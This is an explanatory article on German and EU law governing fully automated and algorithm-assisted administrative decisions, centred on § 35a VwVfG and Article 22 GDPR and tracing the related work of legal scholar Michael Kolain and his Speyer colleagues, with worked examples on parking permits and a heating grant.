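# Michael Kolain on algorithmic and fully automated administrative decisions in German law

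## Michael Kolain, Mario Martini and the law on administrative decisions

Michael Kolain is a German legal scholar who works on the regulation of digital technology, especially its use by the state. He spent part of his career at the Deutsches Forschungsinstitut für öffentliche Verwaltung (FÖV), a research institute for public administration in Speyer, where the law professor Mario Martini led a programme on digitalisation. One of the topics Martini's group worked on was administrative decisions that software prepares or issues. Such decisions raise the questions of when a machine may decide a citizen's case alone, what the authority must tell the citizen, and how a court can check the result.

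Germany has had general legislation on fully automated decisions since 2017. On 1 January of that year, the main parts of a law modernising tax procedure came into force and expressly allowed tax offices to issue notices that no official has worked on. The *Jahresbericht 2018* (Deutsches Forschungsinstitut für öffentliche Verwaltung, 2018) recounts that Parliament made parallel changes to the Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz (VwVfG), the federal Administrative Procedure Act, and to the Tenth Book of the Social Code, which governs procedure for social benefits. Parliament wanted the three codes of procedure to develop along largely the same lines.

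Several people in Speyer wrote about these rules, but they did not all sign the same texts, and Kolain's name does not appear on some of the most relevant ones.

### Kolain's posts

The *Jahresbericht 2017* (2017) of the Deutsches Forschungsinstitut für öffentliche Verwaltung lists Kolain among the institute's research staff as of December 2016. It gives his title as "Assessor", which German lawyers hold after passing both state examinations. He later became scientific coordinator of Martini's research unit, "Transformation of the State in the Digital Age", according to *Michael Kolain*, his profile page at the Robotics & AI Law Society (RAILS). He sits on the society's executive board.

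According to the same profile, much of his work concerned blockchains, the shared digital ledgers best known from cryptocurrencies. He belonged to the expert panel of the European Blockchain Observatory and Forum and represented consumers' interests in the blockchain work of German, European and international standards bodies. He also advised the Berlin think tank iRights.Lab.

In October 2022 he became an adviser on digital policy in the German parliament. It is uncertain whether he still holds that post in late 2026, because the RAILS profile is undated and does not mention any member of parliament or parliamentary group he works for. The *About* page of the RAILS blog lists him only as a "legal expert", and the organisers of We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy that RAILS brought to Berlin in April 2026, introduce him only as a RAILS host.

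He is the blog's editor in chief together with Martin Ebers, the president of RAILS and a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They publish articles, generally of 1,000 to 1,500 words and without footnotes, for readers who are interested in science but have no legal training.

Martini held more senior and more public posts than Kolain. The title page of his expert opinion *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (Martini, 2019) lists him as holder of a chair in administrative science and public law at the university in Speyer. He also headed the institute's digitalisation programme and sat on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission. He wrote the opinion alone, for Germany's federation of consumer organisations. It proposes a system for controlling algorithmic decisions.

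### What kind of decision is it?

German lawyers begin with the legal character of a decision and turn to the technology afterwards. Four concepts do most of the work.

A letter from a town that sets a household's waste-collection fee for the year at 180 euros is an administrative act (Verwaltungsakt). Under § 35 VwVfG, that is a measure by which an authority settles an individual case under public law, with direct legal effect on someone outside the administration. The town's fee bylaw is not an administrative act because it applies to everybody, and neither is a leaflet explaining the fee, because it settles nothing.

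In its account of a project on the forms of EU administrative action, the Deutsches Forschungsinstitut für öffentliche Verwaltung explains why this label matters. In German law, the form of a measure determines the procedure the authority must follow, the formal requirements, the available legal protection, the means of enforcement and the binding effect. For the household in the example, the binding effect matters most. If it misses the deadline for a challenge, it will as a rule have to pay the 180 euros even if the town has miscalculated. Software makes this problem more serious, because one wrong formula can affect thousands of notices, and each becomes final unless its recipient objects.

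Granting a driving licence is an example of a bound decision, meaning that the statute fixes the outcome once its conditions are met. An applicant who is old enough, has done the training, has passed both tests and is fit to drive must get the licence. The official cannot refuse for other reasons, such as the number of drivers already in the town. Checking the age limit and the test results is ideal work for a computer, but other parts of a bound decision can be hard to automate. An applicant with a history of epilepsy or drink-driving may need a medical report to establish fitness to drive, and somebody has to read it and draw a conclusion.

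Discretion (Ermessen) is the authority's statutory freedom to choose among lawful outcomes. A café owner who wants to put tables on the pavement needs a permit, which the town may grant, refuse or grant with conditions, such as a ten o'clock closing time. Under § 40 VwVfG the town must use this freedom for the purpose the legislature intended and stay within the legal limits. A court will check that the town did so, but not whether eleven o'clock would have been a better closing time. The town may adopt guidelines so that it treats similar cafés alike, but it must remain willing to depart from them in unusual cases. An official who believes that the guideline leaves no choice makes a legal error by failing to exercise discretion.

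A margin of assessment (Beurteilungsspielraum) concerns whether a vague term in a statute applies, unlike discretion, which concerns what to do once the statute's conditions are met. The standard example is a school examination. If a pupil sues over a final-year essay marked "adequate", the judges examine whether the school followed the procedure, got the facts right and kept irrelevant considerations out. They will normally not mark the essay again, because they cannot recreate the examination or the examiner's comparison with the other essays. Most vague terms, such as "fit to drive", carry no such margin, so courts review their application in full and can replace the authority's view with their own.

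### Full and partial automation

A fully automated administrative act is one that an authority issues without any official working on the individual case. For example, a taxpayer files a return online, and a program compares it with the data it holds, calculates the tax and sends the notice. In a partly automated decision, software does some or nearly all of the work, but an official issues the result. The tax decision would be partly automated if the program flagged an unusual deduction and a tax officer looked at it before the notice went out.

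The distinction has legal consequences under both German and EU law. § 35a VwVfG covers only full automation and permits it only where a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

In practice, the legal categories capture whether a human took part in a decision much better than how much that human contributed. An official who reads the file and sometimes departs from the software's proposal clearly decides the case, but one who confirms several hundred proposals in a morning may not have judged any of them, despite formally taking part in each. Anyone who wants to avoid the rules on full automation therefore has an incentive to add such an official at the end of the process.

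### Who wrote what

The institute's annual report for 2017 covers sixteen projects in the digitalisation programme, fifteen of them then running and one complete. Kolain is listed on two of them, both with Martini and David Nink, another lawyer on the research staff.

The project closest to administrative decisions by software was not among them. Jan Ziekow, the institute's director, and Nadja Braun Binder ran it from January 2016 to August 2017, on the need for regulation and the legal limits of fully automated administrative procedures. They followed the bill through parliament and examined whether a draft that the government had first planned for tax law alone could serve as a model for the VwVfG. They asked which procedures suit full automation, whether the authority needs a risk management system that picks out cases for closer checking, how far it may depart from its duty to investigate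 the facts itself, and what happens to the procedural rights of the people concerned.

Martini and Nink, not Kolain, wrote the main article from Speyer on the new provision, "Wenn Maschinen entscheiden..." ("When machines decide..."), which appeared in a leading journal of administrative law in 2017. Martini alone wrote the commentary on Article 22 GDPR in a handbook published that year. In April 2017 Nink spoke on automated procedures to a subcommittee of the interior ministers' conference, and in September the advisory board on administrative procedure law at the Federal Ministry of the Interior invited Martini as an expert on fully automated administrative acts.

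Kolain's own list for 2017, by contrast, consists of an essay on blockchains and the idea of a perfect code of laws, a chapter with Christian Wirth called "Multichain-Governance", a two-page conference report with Anne Leßner on blockchain technology and IT security, and two talks with Wirth. The talk in Berlin in December, on blockchain technology in public administration, comes closest to the subject of state decisions. None of these titles refers to § 35a VwVfG.

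Kolain worked with Martini and Nink on a project about the control of algorithms as a task for regulation, planned to run from 2016 to the end of 2018. In the project description, they start from the claim that algorithms are not free of values, because programmers build in ethical premises and aims that the people affected usually cannot see. As society hands automated systems more tasks, and more sensitive ones, they consider it more urgent to determine the constitutional limits on using such systems, the methods for checking them, and which state bodies should do the checking.

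They turn next to Article 22 GDPR, which they read as a set of hurdles. An automated individual decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a legal provision authorises it or the person concerned has consented. For an authority, legal authorisation matters most, since citizens rarely have a contract with a body such as the tax office, and consent is doubtful where one side holds public power. They do not single out the state here. They see codes of conduct and other forms of supervised self-regulation as a model for winning public acceptance and expect data protection impact assessments to become important, and these instruments are for companies at least as much as for authorities.

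A sister project, funded by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, applied the same concern to internet-connected household devices. Martini ran it with Wiebke Fröhlich and Cornelius Wiesner, so its results are not Kolain's either.

### A "digital" law of public order

Kolain's second project with Martini and Nink concerned the police and other authorities responsible for public safety. The German law governing these authorities, the law of public order (Ordnungsrecht), determines when they may act against a danger and how far they may intrude on people's rights.

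The Deutsches Forschungsinstitut für öffentliche Verwaltung's project description argues that legislators wrote the existing provisions for an analogue world, and that the digital means police now use to search and investigate do not fit neatly under the old powers. Practitioners rely on analogies, or argue that a statute permitting one measure must also permit a milder one. The courts have to decide whether such arguments hold. This gives them great influence over an important social development and moves them away from applying the law towards what the description calls quasi-legislative tasks. As a remedy, the description proposes clear statutes on a secure constitutional footing.

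Body cameras are the paper's own example of a new method, and they show the risk of extending a statute by analogy. A statute might allow the police to film a public square from a fixed camera on a mast, and a judge might extend it to a small camera on an officer's shoulder. The officer could then walk into a flat and record the voices of people who have nothing to do with the incident. The legislature did not weigh that intrusion when it approved the fixed camera, so the judge would in effect be granting a new power whose conditions no parliament has debated.

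On the other hand, courts cannot turn a case away because the statute is old, so they have to fill the gap when parliament has not legislated. Police statutes also contain a general clause, a catch-all power to avert dangers, because no legislature can foresee every danger. And a provision that describes one device in detail may be out of date when the next device arrives.

These points weaken the argument more for minor measures than for serious ones. German police law already has separate provisions, known as standard measures, for recurring intrusions such as identity checks and searches of homes, each with its own conditions. Martini, Kolain and Nink's proposal to add digital standard measures is fairly conservative. It is most convincing for the mass analysis of data, where the intrusion is deep and many of the people affected have given no cause for it. However, Martini, Kolain and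 Nink wrote the description midway through the project. They promise concrete drafts of such powers but include none, and they concede that research on the new methods had barely begun.

The project bears on automated decisions only indirectly, through its view of who should make the rules, because a body camera does not issue administrative acts. The three authors wanted parliament to write an express provision for police technology before the courts had to improvise one. Parliament had just done this for automated administrative acts, though the project description does not draw the parallel. The description is still the best documented statement under Kolain's name on how the state's use of new technology relates to the statute that permits it.

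### The blockchain as a "perfect code of laws"

Kolain wrote his 2017 essay alone and on a different technology, the blockchain. In the title he asks whether it is a "vollkommenes Gesetzbuch", a perfect code of laws, and the subtitle describes the essay as reflections from legal history on how to resolve conflicts in smart contracts. The sixteen-page essay appeared in a volume that Martini edited with Hermann Hill and Dieter Kugelmann.

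A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in parallel, so that no single participant can change an entry unnoticed. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that carries out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment as soon as a carrier registers the delivery. Smart contracts are appealing because nobody has to trust the other side to pay. But if the parcel contains the wrong goods, the program still releases the payment, as its code provides, and the buyer needs someone who can consider more than the code.

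Legislators have long had a similar hope. The drafters of the Prussian General Land Law of 1794 wrote many thousands of provisions so that judges would find an answer to every dispute and have little left to interpret. Cases still arose that the drafters had not foreseen. Anyone who expects program code to settle all conflicts in advance faces the same problem in a more severe form, because a program cannot read an old provision generously as a judge can.

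The title of Kolain's essay does not indicate how he answered his question, and the institute's bibliography lists the essay without a summary. An answer would also not transfer directly to administrative law. The parties to a smart contract have agreed to its terms, whereas an authority imposes an administrative act unilaterally. However, the recipient of an administrative act can ask a court to annul it, while a participant in a blockchain may find no one with the power to reverse an entry.

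### "Automatisch erlaubt?" and the work since

In January 2020 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation in Gütersloh, published *Automatisch erlaubt?* ("Automatically permitted?") by Martini, Botta, Nink and Kolain. The 89-page study tests five uses of algorithmic systems against the law. It is number 11 in the foundation's series on the ethics of algorithms.

The imprint credits the whole study to all four authors. Kolain therefore put his name to its conclusions, but it would be wrong to present them as his personal view or Martini's. The study examines when the law permits algorithmic systems, a much wider category than administrative acts, so its title alone is no reason to treat it as a commentary on § 35a VwVfG.

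At RAILS, Kolain has mostly appeared as an organiser and interviewer. In November 2023 he arranged a webinar on facial recognition in law enforcement with Gizem Gültekin-Várkonyi of the University of Szeged, according to the RAILS events list. Like the police methods in the public-order project, facial recognition raises the question of whether its use has a sufficient legal basis.

The webinar on 13 April 2026, ten days before the Berlin conference began, was more closely related to public administration. Kolain's guest was Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. In a new paper, Hartzog and Jessica Silbey had argued that AI systems are harmful by design because they erode expertise, cut deliberation short and isolate people, and so slowly destroy institutions such as the rule of law and the free press. If they are right, a statute that only determines which administrative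 decisions a machine may take would be too narrow a response, because software that only advises would also cause damage. The organisers of We Robot announced that Kolain would "unpack the argument" with Hartzog and ask what, if anything, can be done. Kolain's role was to interview Hartzog, so the announcement does not show whether he shares the thesis. These sources do not document his own view of § 35a VwVfG.

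## When a machine may issue an administrative act alone

Under § 35a VwVfG, a machine may issue an administrative act alone only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, according to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an online edition of the Act.

The provision settled an old dispute. Since the late 1950s some lawyers had argued that an administrative act requires an act of human will, which a machine cannot supply. Others replied that officials form this will when they decide to let software decide a type of case. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, an overview of the provision by two administrative lawyers, find the reply convincing. They write that one function of § 35a is to make clear that fully automated administrative acts exist.

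### The conditions

The Act does not define full automation. Ludwigs and Velling distinguish it from partial automation by who establishes the facts. In the typical partly automated procedure, an official establishes them and the software applies the law, while in a fully automated one the software also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. If a clerk corrects an address and returns the case to the program, the act remains fully automated because its content has not changed. Whether the notice goes out by post or electronically also makes no difference.

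An act of parliament, a regulation or a municipal bylaw can give the permission, and it need not mention § 35a. Internal guidelines are not enough, because the authority would be giving itself permission. If the decisions are essential to the exercise of fundamental rights, constitutional law requires an act of parliament. Ludwigs and Velling also give a practical reason for leaving the choice to the legislature. When software applies a statute, each amendment must also be programmed, which can take considerable time, and they argue that the legislature should decide where to accept that delay.

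Legislatures have granted few permissions so far. The best-known ones cover online car registration and, since June 2020, notices for the broadcasting fee. The country chapter *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) also lists provisions on batteries, electrical equipment and federal travel expenses. Read strictly, the requirement for permission would also apply to traffic lights, which give binding orders without any official. Some scholars exempt devices established long before 2017, while others find the permission in the road traffic regulations.

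§ 35a is federal law, but a town normally follows its state's procedure act. Seven states have copied the provision, and six refer to the federal Act as it currently stands. Bremen and Thuringia had done neither when Ludwigs and Velling wrote, and the two scholars considered full automation there probably unlawful unless a special provision allowed it. Bavaria has taken a different approach.

Tax offices and social benefit authorities have wider powers. § 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung) and § 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code authorise full automation directly, so the authority needs no further permission. Their limit is also looser, since software may decide as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. § 155(4) covers tax assessments and closely related decisions. § 31a applies to social administration in general, for example when an authority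 adjusts thousands of ongoing benefit payments at once.

In practice, the limits in § 35a and § 31a are more similar than their wording suggests. The Finance Committee of the Bundestag, which proposed both provisions, explained that in social law an official must handle every case that involves discretion or a margin of assessment, or in which a machine cannot apply the statutory conditions to the facts.

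### A resident's parking permit

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer list resident parking permits among the mass procedures in which authorities issue many similar decisions. A hypothetical town in North Rhine-Westphalia, one of the states that copied § 35a, can serve as an example. Its rules are invented and leave federal road traffic law aside.

At first, the town's bylaw gives a permit to everyone whose main home is in the zone and who has a car registered in their own name. The software checks two registers and sends out a permit or a refusal. This is a bound decision, so § 35a allows full automation, but only if the bylaw also authorizes software to issue the permits, however trivial the check is.

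Even in this simple version, some cases need an official. For example, an applicant may write that she moved in on Monday and that the register is out of date. Under § 24(1) VwVfG, the authority must consider facts a person reports if they matter to the case and the automatic procedure would miss them. The program therefore has to pass her application to an official.

The council then adds a hardship clause, under which the town *may* also give a permit to a non-resident. A woman who lives across town and spends every night with her sick father applies. Because the town now has discretion, § 35a does not let software decide her case alone. Nothing should change for residents, who meet the fixed conditions and can get a permit without anyone exercising discretion. But refusing a non-resident now includes a decision not to make an exception, so an official has to look at each of these cases.

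Finally, the council replaces "may" with "must", so a non-resident must receive a permit if she has a "compelling need" for it, and the decision is bound again. The term is vague, but it gives the authority no margin of assessment, and a court would review its application in full. The wording of § 35a therefore allows the software to decide, although judging whether nightly care is a compelling need is no easier than before.

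Scholars disagree about what to do with this odd result. Ulrich Stelkens and others would also exclude vague terms that are hard to apply from full automation. They argue that parliament excluded margins of assessment mainly because the terms involved are complex, and less because of how closely courts review them. In a 2018 article, Martini and Nink gave the example of a "prevailing public interest", which leads to a bound decision but which an algorithm cannot assess.

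Ludwigs and Velling share the concern but reject the solution because neither the wording nor the history of § 35a supports it. They expect § 24(1) to solve most of the problem, since complex cases usually involve individual facts that the program would miss. This helps the daughter if she describes her father's illness, but less if she only ticks a box marked "family reasons", because the authority then has no particular fact to consider. The tax and social law formula handles her case better because, under it, a vague term that is hard to apply is itself a reason to involve an official.

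### Should software exercise discretion?

The argument for excluding discretionary decisions from full automation is that Parliament grants discretion so that an authority can do justice to the individual case, including circumstances nobody foresaw when drafting the statute. Few German lawyers dispute that this is the purpose of discretion, and the law on errors of discretion depends on it.

The Finance Committee stated that exercising discretion requires an act of human will, as does assessing an individual case. This premise is weak by itself, because lawyers had already rejected the same objection to automated acts in general by locating the human will in the decision to use the software. Anyone who raises the objection again for discretion has to explain why that answer no longer works. The best explanation is that in a bound decision the statute has already fixed the outcome, so whoever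 approves a correct program also approves its results. The hardship clause still requires someone to choose, and the official who approved the program last year cannot have made a choice about the daughter because that official knew nothing about her.

The last premise is about the limits of formal rules. A conventional program applies rules that programmers fixed in advance, so it can respond only to circumstances they provided for. The premise holds for these deterministic algorithms, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that authorities mainly use them. However, Ludwigs and Velling qualify their claim that automatic systems cannot do justice to the individual case with the words "at least so far".

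That caveat has become important because a language model can read the daughter's letter and take account of a circumstance that no programmer listed. But Ludwigs and Velling point out that the decisions of self-learning systems are much harder to reconstruct afterwards, and they cite Martini and Nink's 2017 article for the common description of such systems as a "black box". Courts review discretion by examining the considerations behind a decision, so they have little to examine if nobody can reliably say what those considerations were. The argument from responsibility has therefore held up better than the argument from technical limits.

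One reply is that discretion sometimes "shrinks to zero", meaning that only one outcome would be lawful. Most of the writers whom Ludwigs and Velling cite accept that § 35a then allows full automation. Ludwigs and Velling agree, because the decision is then in substance bound, but only if the reason for the shrinkage is a general one. If the town's discretion shrinks because the father could die without help at night, the program would have to recognise that danger itself, which is the kind of assessment that the exclusion reserves for a human.

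Guidelines can provide general reasons for decisions. If the town decides that carers with an official certificate of the patient's care needs always get a permit, it is then bound to treat like cases alike, and a program can check the certificate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this kind of self-binding a borderline case of permissible automation.

It remains borderline because a guideline covers only the normal case. According to Ludwigs and Velling, Martini and Nink argued in 2017 that § 35a does not permit full automation where a statute prescribes a normal outcome but leaves room to depart from it, because the authority must still check each case for unusual features that require a different outcome. The same objection applies to the town's guideline, since a carer with a certificate may, for example, own three cars and want permits for all of them.

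A sensible compromise would be to automate favourable decisions under a guideline and send every intended refusal to an official. Some authorities already send refusals to an official. This would not satisfy the neighbours who compete for the same parking spaces, but applicants facing refusal, who have the most to lose from a rigid rule, would get a human decision.

Other critics think § 35a is too strict. Ludwigs and Velling quote Stegmüller, who in 2018 called the exclusion of discretionary decisions a "massive brake" on e-government. Stegmüller also considered the need for a separate permission formalistic and hostile to e-government, and argued that a few extra words in § 35 would have been enough to clarify that automated acts exist. Schröder would keep a limit but prefers the open formula of tax law, which can adapt as technology improves.

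The complaint has some merit. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find that authorities have hardly used full automation, partly because the legal framework is restrictive. But parliament can lift the restrictions for any field it chooses. More specific statutes take precedence over the VwVfG, so a special law may allow software to exercise discretion, within constitutional limits. In this respect, § 35a mainly serves as a warning to the legislature. Dropping the permission requirement would also achieve less than Stegmüller hoped, because EU law requires a legal basis anyway.

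### Article 22 GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 GDPR applies to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The exception that matters to authorities, Article 22(2)(b), allows such a decision if an EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

The permission under § 35a is thus meant to ensure both that only suitable procedures run fully automatically and that they comply with Article 22. Martini and Nink appear to have made this connection early, in a 2017 article on automated procedures and the protection of personality, a constitutional right from which German courts derived data protection. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite the article for this view.

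A permission can satisfy German law and still fall short of the GDPR. If the town's bylaw merely allows software to issue parking permits, it meets the permission requirement of § 35a. Under Article 22, it also matters whether the bylaw and the general law on procedure together protect the applicant. The duty to consider individual facts under § 24(1) helps provide that protection. A right to have a human reconsider the decision would also help. The GDPR guarantees this right when automation rests on a contract or consent, but does not expressly prescribe it for decisions authorised by law.

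In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder to get around these limits by adding an official who merely signs the software's proposals. Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes the score to banks. The Court held that the score is itself an automated individual decision if it largely determines whether the bank refuses credit, even when a bank employee formally takes the final decision.

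The reasoning in the case also applies to public authorities, although none was involved. Suppose the town buys software that scores hardship applications from 0 to 100, and an official approves everything above 70 and refuses the rest. Under the VwVfG, these decisions are only partly automated because an official issues them, so § 35a does not apply. Under the GDPR, the score would probably count as an automated decision, and the town would need a law that authorises it and provides safeguards. The official would also err under German law by not exercising the discretion that the hardship clause grants.

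Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, drawing on the Italian scholar Silvano, explain a drawback of the judgment. Whether a human took part is a fairly objective question, but it can be difficult to prove how strongly that human relied on a score. The best evidence would be how often officials depart from the software's proposal. The authority has these figures and a refused applicant does not, so courts should expect the authority to produce them.

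### Unlawful or void

Once the deadline for a challenge has passed, an unlawful act is final unless it is void, in which case it never had any effect.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer conclude that the act is unlawful but normally not void if only the permission is missing. They rely on Martini and Nink's 2018 article and on the practical difficulty of telling full from partial automation. The authority cannot repair the error afterwards, because it is not among the procedural errors that § 45 VwVfG allows an authority to correct. An official would have to conduct a new procedure and issue a new act.

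The error may still have no consequences. Under § 46 VwVfG, a person cannot have an act annulled merely because of a procedural error if the error clearly did not influence the outcome. Under the first version of the parking rules, a motorist who lives outside the zone would have been refused whether an official or a program had checked the registers. A town that automates simple bound decisions without permission therefore risks little under the VwVfG as long as its program works correctly. It is less certain that § 46 can also excuse a breach of Article 22, which is EU law.

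If software has decided a case that called for discretion or a margin of assessment, the error is more serious because the act is also flawed in substance. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think such an act may be void under § 44 VwVfG, which generally requires an error to be both particularly serious and obvious. Obviousness will often be hard to establish, because an applicant cannot tell from a refusal letter whether an official read the application.

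### Reform in 2026

The latest federal reform of the VwVfG left § 35a unchanged. The Bundestag passed the amending law on 21 May 2026, according to a progress report by the Bundesregierung (2026). The committee report on the bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), lists amendments on matters such as electronic communication, evidence and early public participation, but none to § 35a.

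Bavaria has gone much further. Its Digital Act of 2022 (Freistaat Bayern, *BayDiG*) already did not exclude discretionary decisions from full automation, and instead required regular checks of fully automated systems for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. The state government's bill of 15 July 2026, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2026), would add a sentence to the state's procedure act allowing an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means, without either of the two limits in § 35a. Another new sentence would permit fully automated procedures and the use of AI in general, unless other rules provide otherwise.

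The weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the state parliament passed the law on a Wednesday, with the votes of the governing CSU and Free Voters. This was most likely 2 December 2026, the date of the radio station Antenne Bayern's report on the dispute, *Was darf KI?*. Florian Herrmann, head of the state chancellery, named grants, procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as the most useful first applications. He argued that decisions made with AI support draw on broader knowledge, and that humans also make decisions that fail in court.

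The opposition replied with versions of the argument from individual justice. Johannes Becher of the Greens accepted automation for standard procedures but wanted humans to decide where experience and tact matter. He called the law a "blank cheque for AI". Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only shift the work to the courts.

Herrmann's point about better knowledge supports using software to advise officials, which § 35a never prohibited, more than it justifies removing the official. The bill does not change the state's rules on the proper use of discretion, and Article 22 GDPR still applies. A Bavarian town could now let software alone decide the daughter's application, but a court would still have to annul a refusal that ignored her circumstances.

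## What the citizen must be asked and told: hearing, reasons and transparency

An authority that decides against someone may owe that person a hearing before the decision, a statement of reasons with it, and information about how the authority's software works. These duties are separate, though people often call them all "transparency". A town could publish its entire program online and still refuse an application without hearing the applicant or giving her reasons.

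The duties to hear the citizen and to give reasons come from the VwVfG, while the duty to disclose how a system works comes mainly from the GDPR. The VwVfG gives authorities considerable freedom in organising a procedure. In a dissertation on automated procedures, Machert treats the duties to investigate, to hear and to give reasons as statutory limits on that freedom.

### The exceptions of 1976

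Under § 28(1) VwVfG, an authority must let a person comment on the relevant facts before it issues an administrative act that interferes with their rights. Under § 39(1), a written or electronic act must state the main factual and legal grounds. Both duties have an exception for acts that an authority issues "with the help of automatic devices", in § 28(2) no. 4 and § 39(2) no. 3. These exceptions are much older than § 35a. Ludwigs and Velling trace them, and a rule that such acts need no signature, to the original Act of 1976.

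The exceptions to the duties to hear the citizen and give reasons are narrower than they first appear. Under the consolidated text from the federal ministry of justice (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz), an authority *may* dispense with a hearing if the circumstances of the case do not call for one. Automation is one example of such circumstances, but the authority must still decide whether to hold a hearing. It may omit reasons for an automated decision only if the circumstances of the case also make them unnecessary.

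The government explained the exceptions in its 1973 bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 7/910*. It said that hearing everybody before a mass mailing would heavily burden the authority, and that the delay would harm the citizens waiting for their notices. It also argued, on grounds of equality, that an authority that normally sends a type of notice without a hearing, such as call-up papers for military service, should not hold one merely because a particular batch is small.

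The exception to the duty to give reasons had a more modest purpose, as the drafters meant it for form notices that anyone can understand without an explanation, such as a bill for a standard licence fee. They otherwise considered reasons important, because people can only defend their rights properly if they know the grounds for a decision. They rejected an exception for people who waive their right to reasons, since authorities might have printed the waiver on their forms.

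A neural network is an "automatic device" in the ordinary sense of the words, but it does not fit the drafters' justification. In explaining the signature rule, they accepted machine decisions where an official had established or checked the data and those data determined the content of the notice without further evaluation. Estimating a probability from thousands of past cases is an evaluation, even when a model does it without an official.

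Courts can deal with this without a new statute, because both exceptions depend on the circumstances of the case. If a learning system refuses an application, the circumstances will nearly always require reasons, since the applicant cannot work out the grounds from the result. The argument that giving reasons burdens the administration has also become weaker, because a program can often print the factors behind a result with little effort. The burden argument is stronger for hearings, where somebody still has to read the replies.

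Writing on AI in European public law, Galetta and Hofmann (2024) insist that automated decisions must comply with the basic principles of public law, but do not rule out that these principles may have to take account of the technology. That could mean reading the 1976 exceptions more strictly for learning systems than for simple calculations.

Parliament could rewrite the exceptions. The federal interior ministry is preparing another VwVfG bill, which the government wanted to bring before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. But the draft wording mentioned in the government's progress report concerns applications that count as complete or approved by operation of law, not hearings or reasons.

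### Facts that the program would miss

When Parliament permitted fully automated acts, it added a safeguard in § 24(1) sentence 3, the duty to consider relevant facts that the program would miss. The states needed the same sentence in their own procedure acts, and not all of them had it immediately. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesverwaltungsverfahrensgesetzes und anderer Gesetze*, a bill from around the end of 2020, was meant to add it to that state's act.

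The duty under § 24(1) sentence 3 only partly makes up for a missing hearing. Citizens have to volunteer the information and guess which facts matter, whereas at a hearing the authority would ask them. If the online form has only tick boxes, they also have nowhere to enter the information.

Tax law handles this better. Under § 150(7) of the Fiscal Code, a tax return that may lead to a fully automated assessment must have a field for information that, in the taxpayer's view, calls for review by an official. If the taxpayer fills it in, an official has to look at the case. The VwVfG does not expressly require such a field, but an authority can hardly comply with § 24(1) without one or an equivalent channel.

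### A refused heating grant

Suppose a city pays 400 euros from its own budget to every household at "serious risk" of being unable to pay for heating this winter. The city's bylaw leaves no discretion and authorises software to decide, so the wording of § 35a permits full automation. The city has trained a statistical model on records of earlier winters. The model uses income, household size, recent moves and payment history with the municipal utility to estimate how likely an applicant is to fall behind with the bills. Anyone who scores above 30 percent gets the money. A pensioner scores 22 percent and receives a refusal.

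His score is low mainly because he has paid every bill on time for two years. The model has no data showing that his sister lent him the money last winter and cannot do so again.

It is doubtful whether the city had to hear the pensioner. The Federal Administrative Court has held that refusing a benefit a person has only applied for does not interfere with their rights in the sense of § 28(1), though many scholars disagree. The duty to hear him would clearly apply if the city wanted to take back a grant it had already awarded, unless it could rely on an exception. Even if the law did not require it, showing him his payment record and asking for comments would have been the simplest way to discover the loan.

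The city now has to explain the refusal. It could cite the bylaw alone and write that the pensioner does not meet the condition of serious risk. This is a legal ground, but it only restates the result. The pensioner could reply that he is poor, without knowing whether anyone disputed that.

The city could also send him the source code, which would give him the most material but perhaps be the least useful answer. In a trained model, the code mostly determines how the program processes data, while what the model has learned is stored in numerical weights. The 1973 Deutscher Bundestag paper sets a sensible standard for a related problem, notices that use codes and symbols instead of words. An average recipient must be able to understand them, and authorities may not expect any special knowledge of data processing. Source code fails that test, but it can still help an expert find errors that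 affect many applicants, for example if the program treats a missing payment record as two years of prompt payment.

The third possibility is to name the main factors in his case. The city would write that he had no arrears in the past 24 months, that it infers from this and his income that he can probably pay, and that two late payments would have changed the result. He could then contest the decision by correcting the payment record if it belongs to the previous tenant or, if the record is accurate, by challenging the inference and reporting the loan, which the city must then consider under § 24(1).

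A language model could write a plausible justification for every refusal, but § 39 requires the letter to state the grounds that actually led the authority to its decision. The letter must also connect the factors with the bylaw. The bylaw's test is whether this household is at serious risk, so it is not enough to say that people without arrears usually manage to pay, because that describes other households.

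Claimants are somewhat better off under the Tenth Book of the Social Code, which governs most German welfare benefits instead of the VwVfG. It has no separate exception to the hearing requirement for acts issued using automatic devices, although it has one for similar acts issued in large numbers. If the authority omits reasons because it used automatic devices, the claimant can demand them within a year.

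### What Martini wanted to change

Martini's 2019 expert opinion for the consumer federation vzbv covers duties to label, inform and give reasons. He thanks Kolain and five others for their support, but Kolain's own position on these duties is undocumented.

Articles 13 and 14 GDPR already required companies and authorities to tell people about a fully automated decision. At least where the decision involved profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, they also had to provide meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. Martini saw a gap where software only prepares a human's decision. He wanted the duties to label and inform to cover all software that is sensitive for fundamental rights, and he drafted an addition to both articles.

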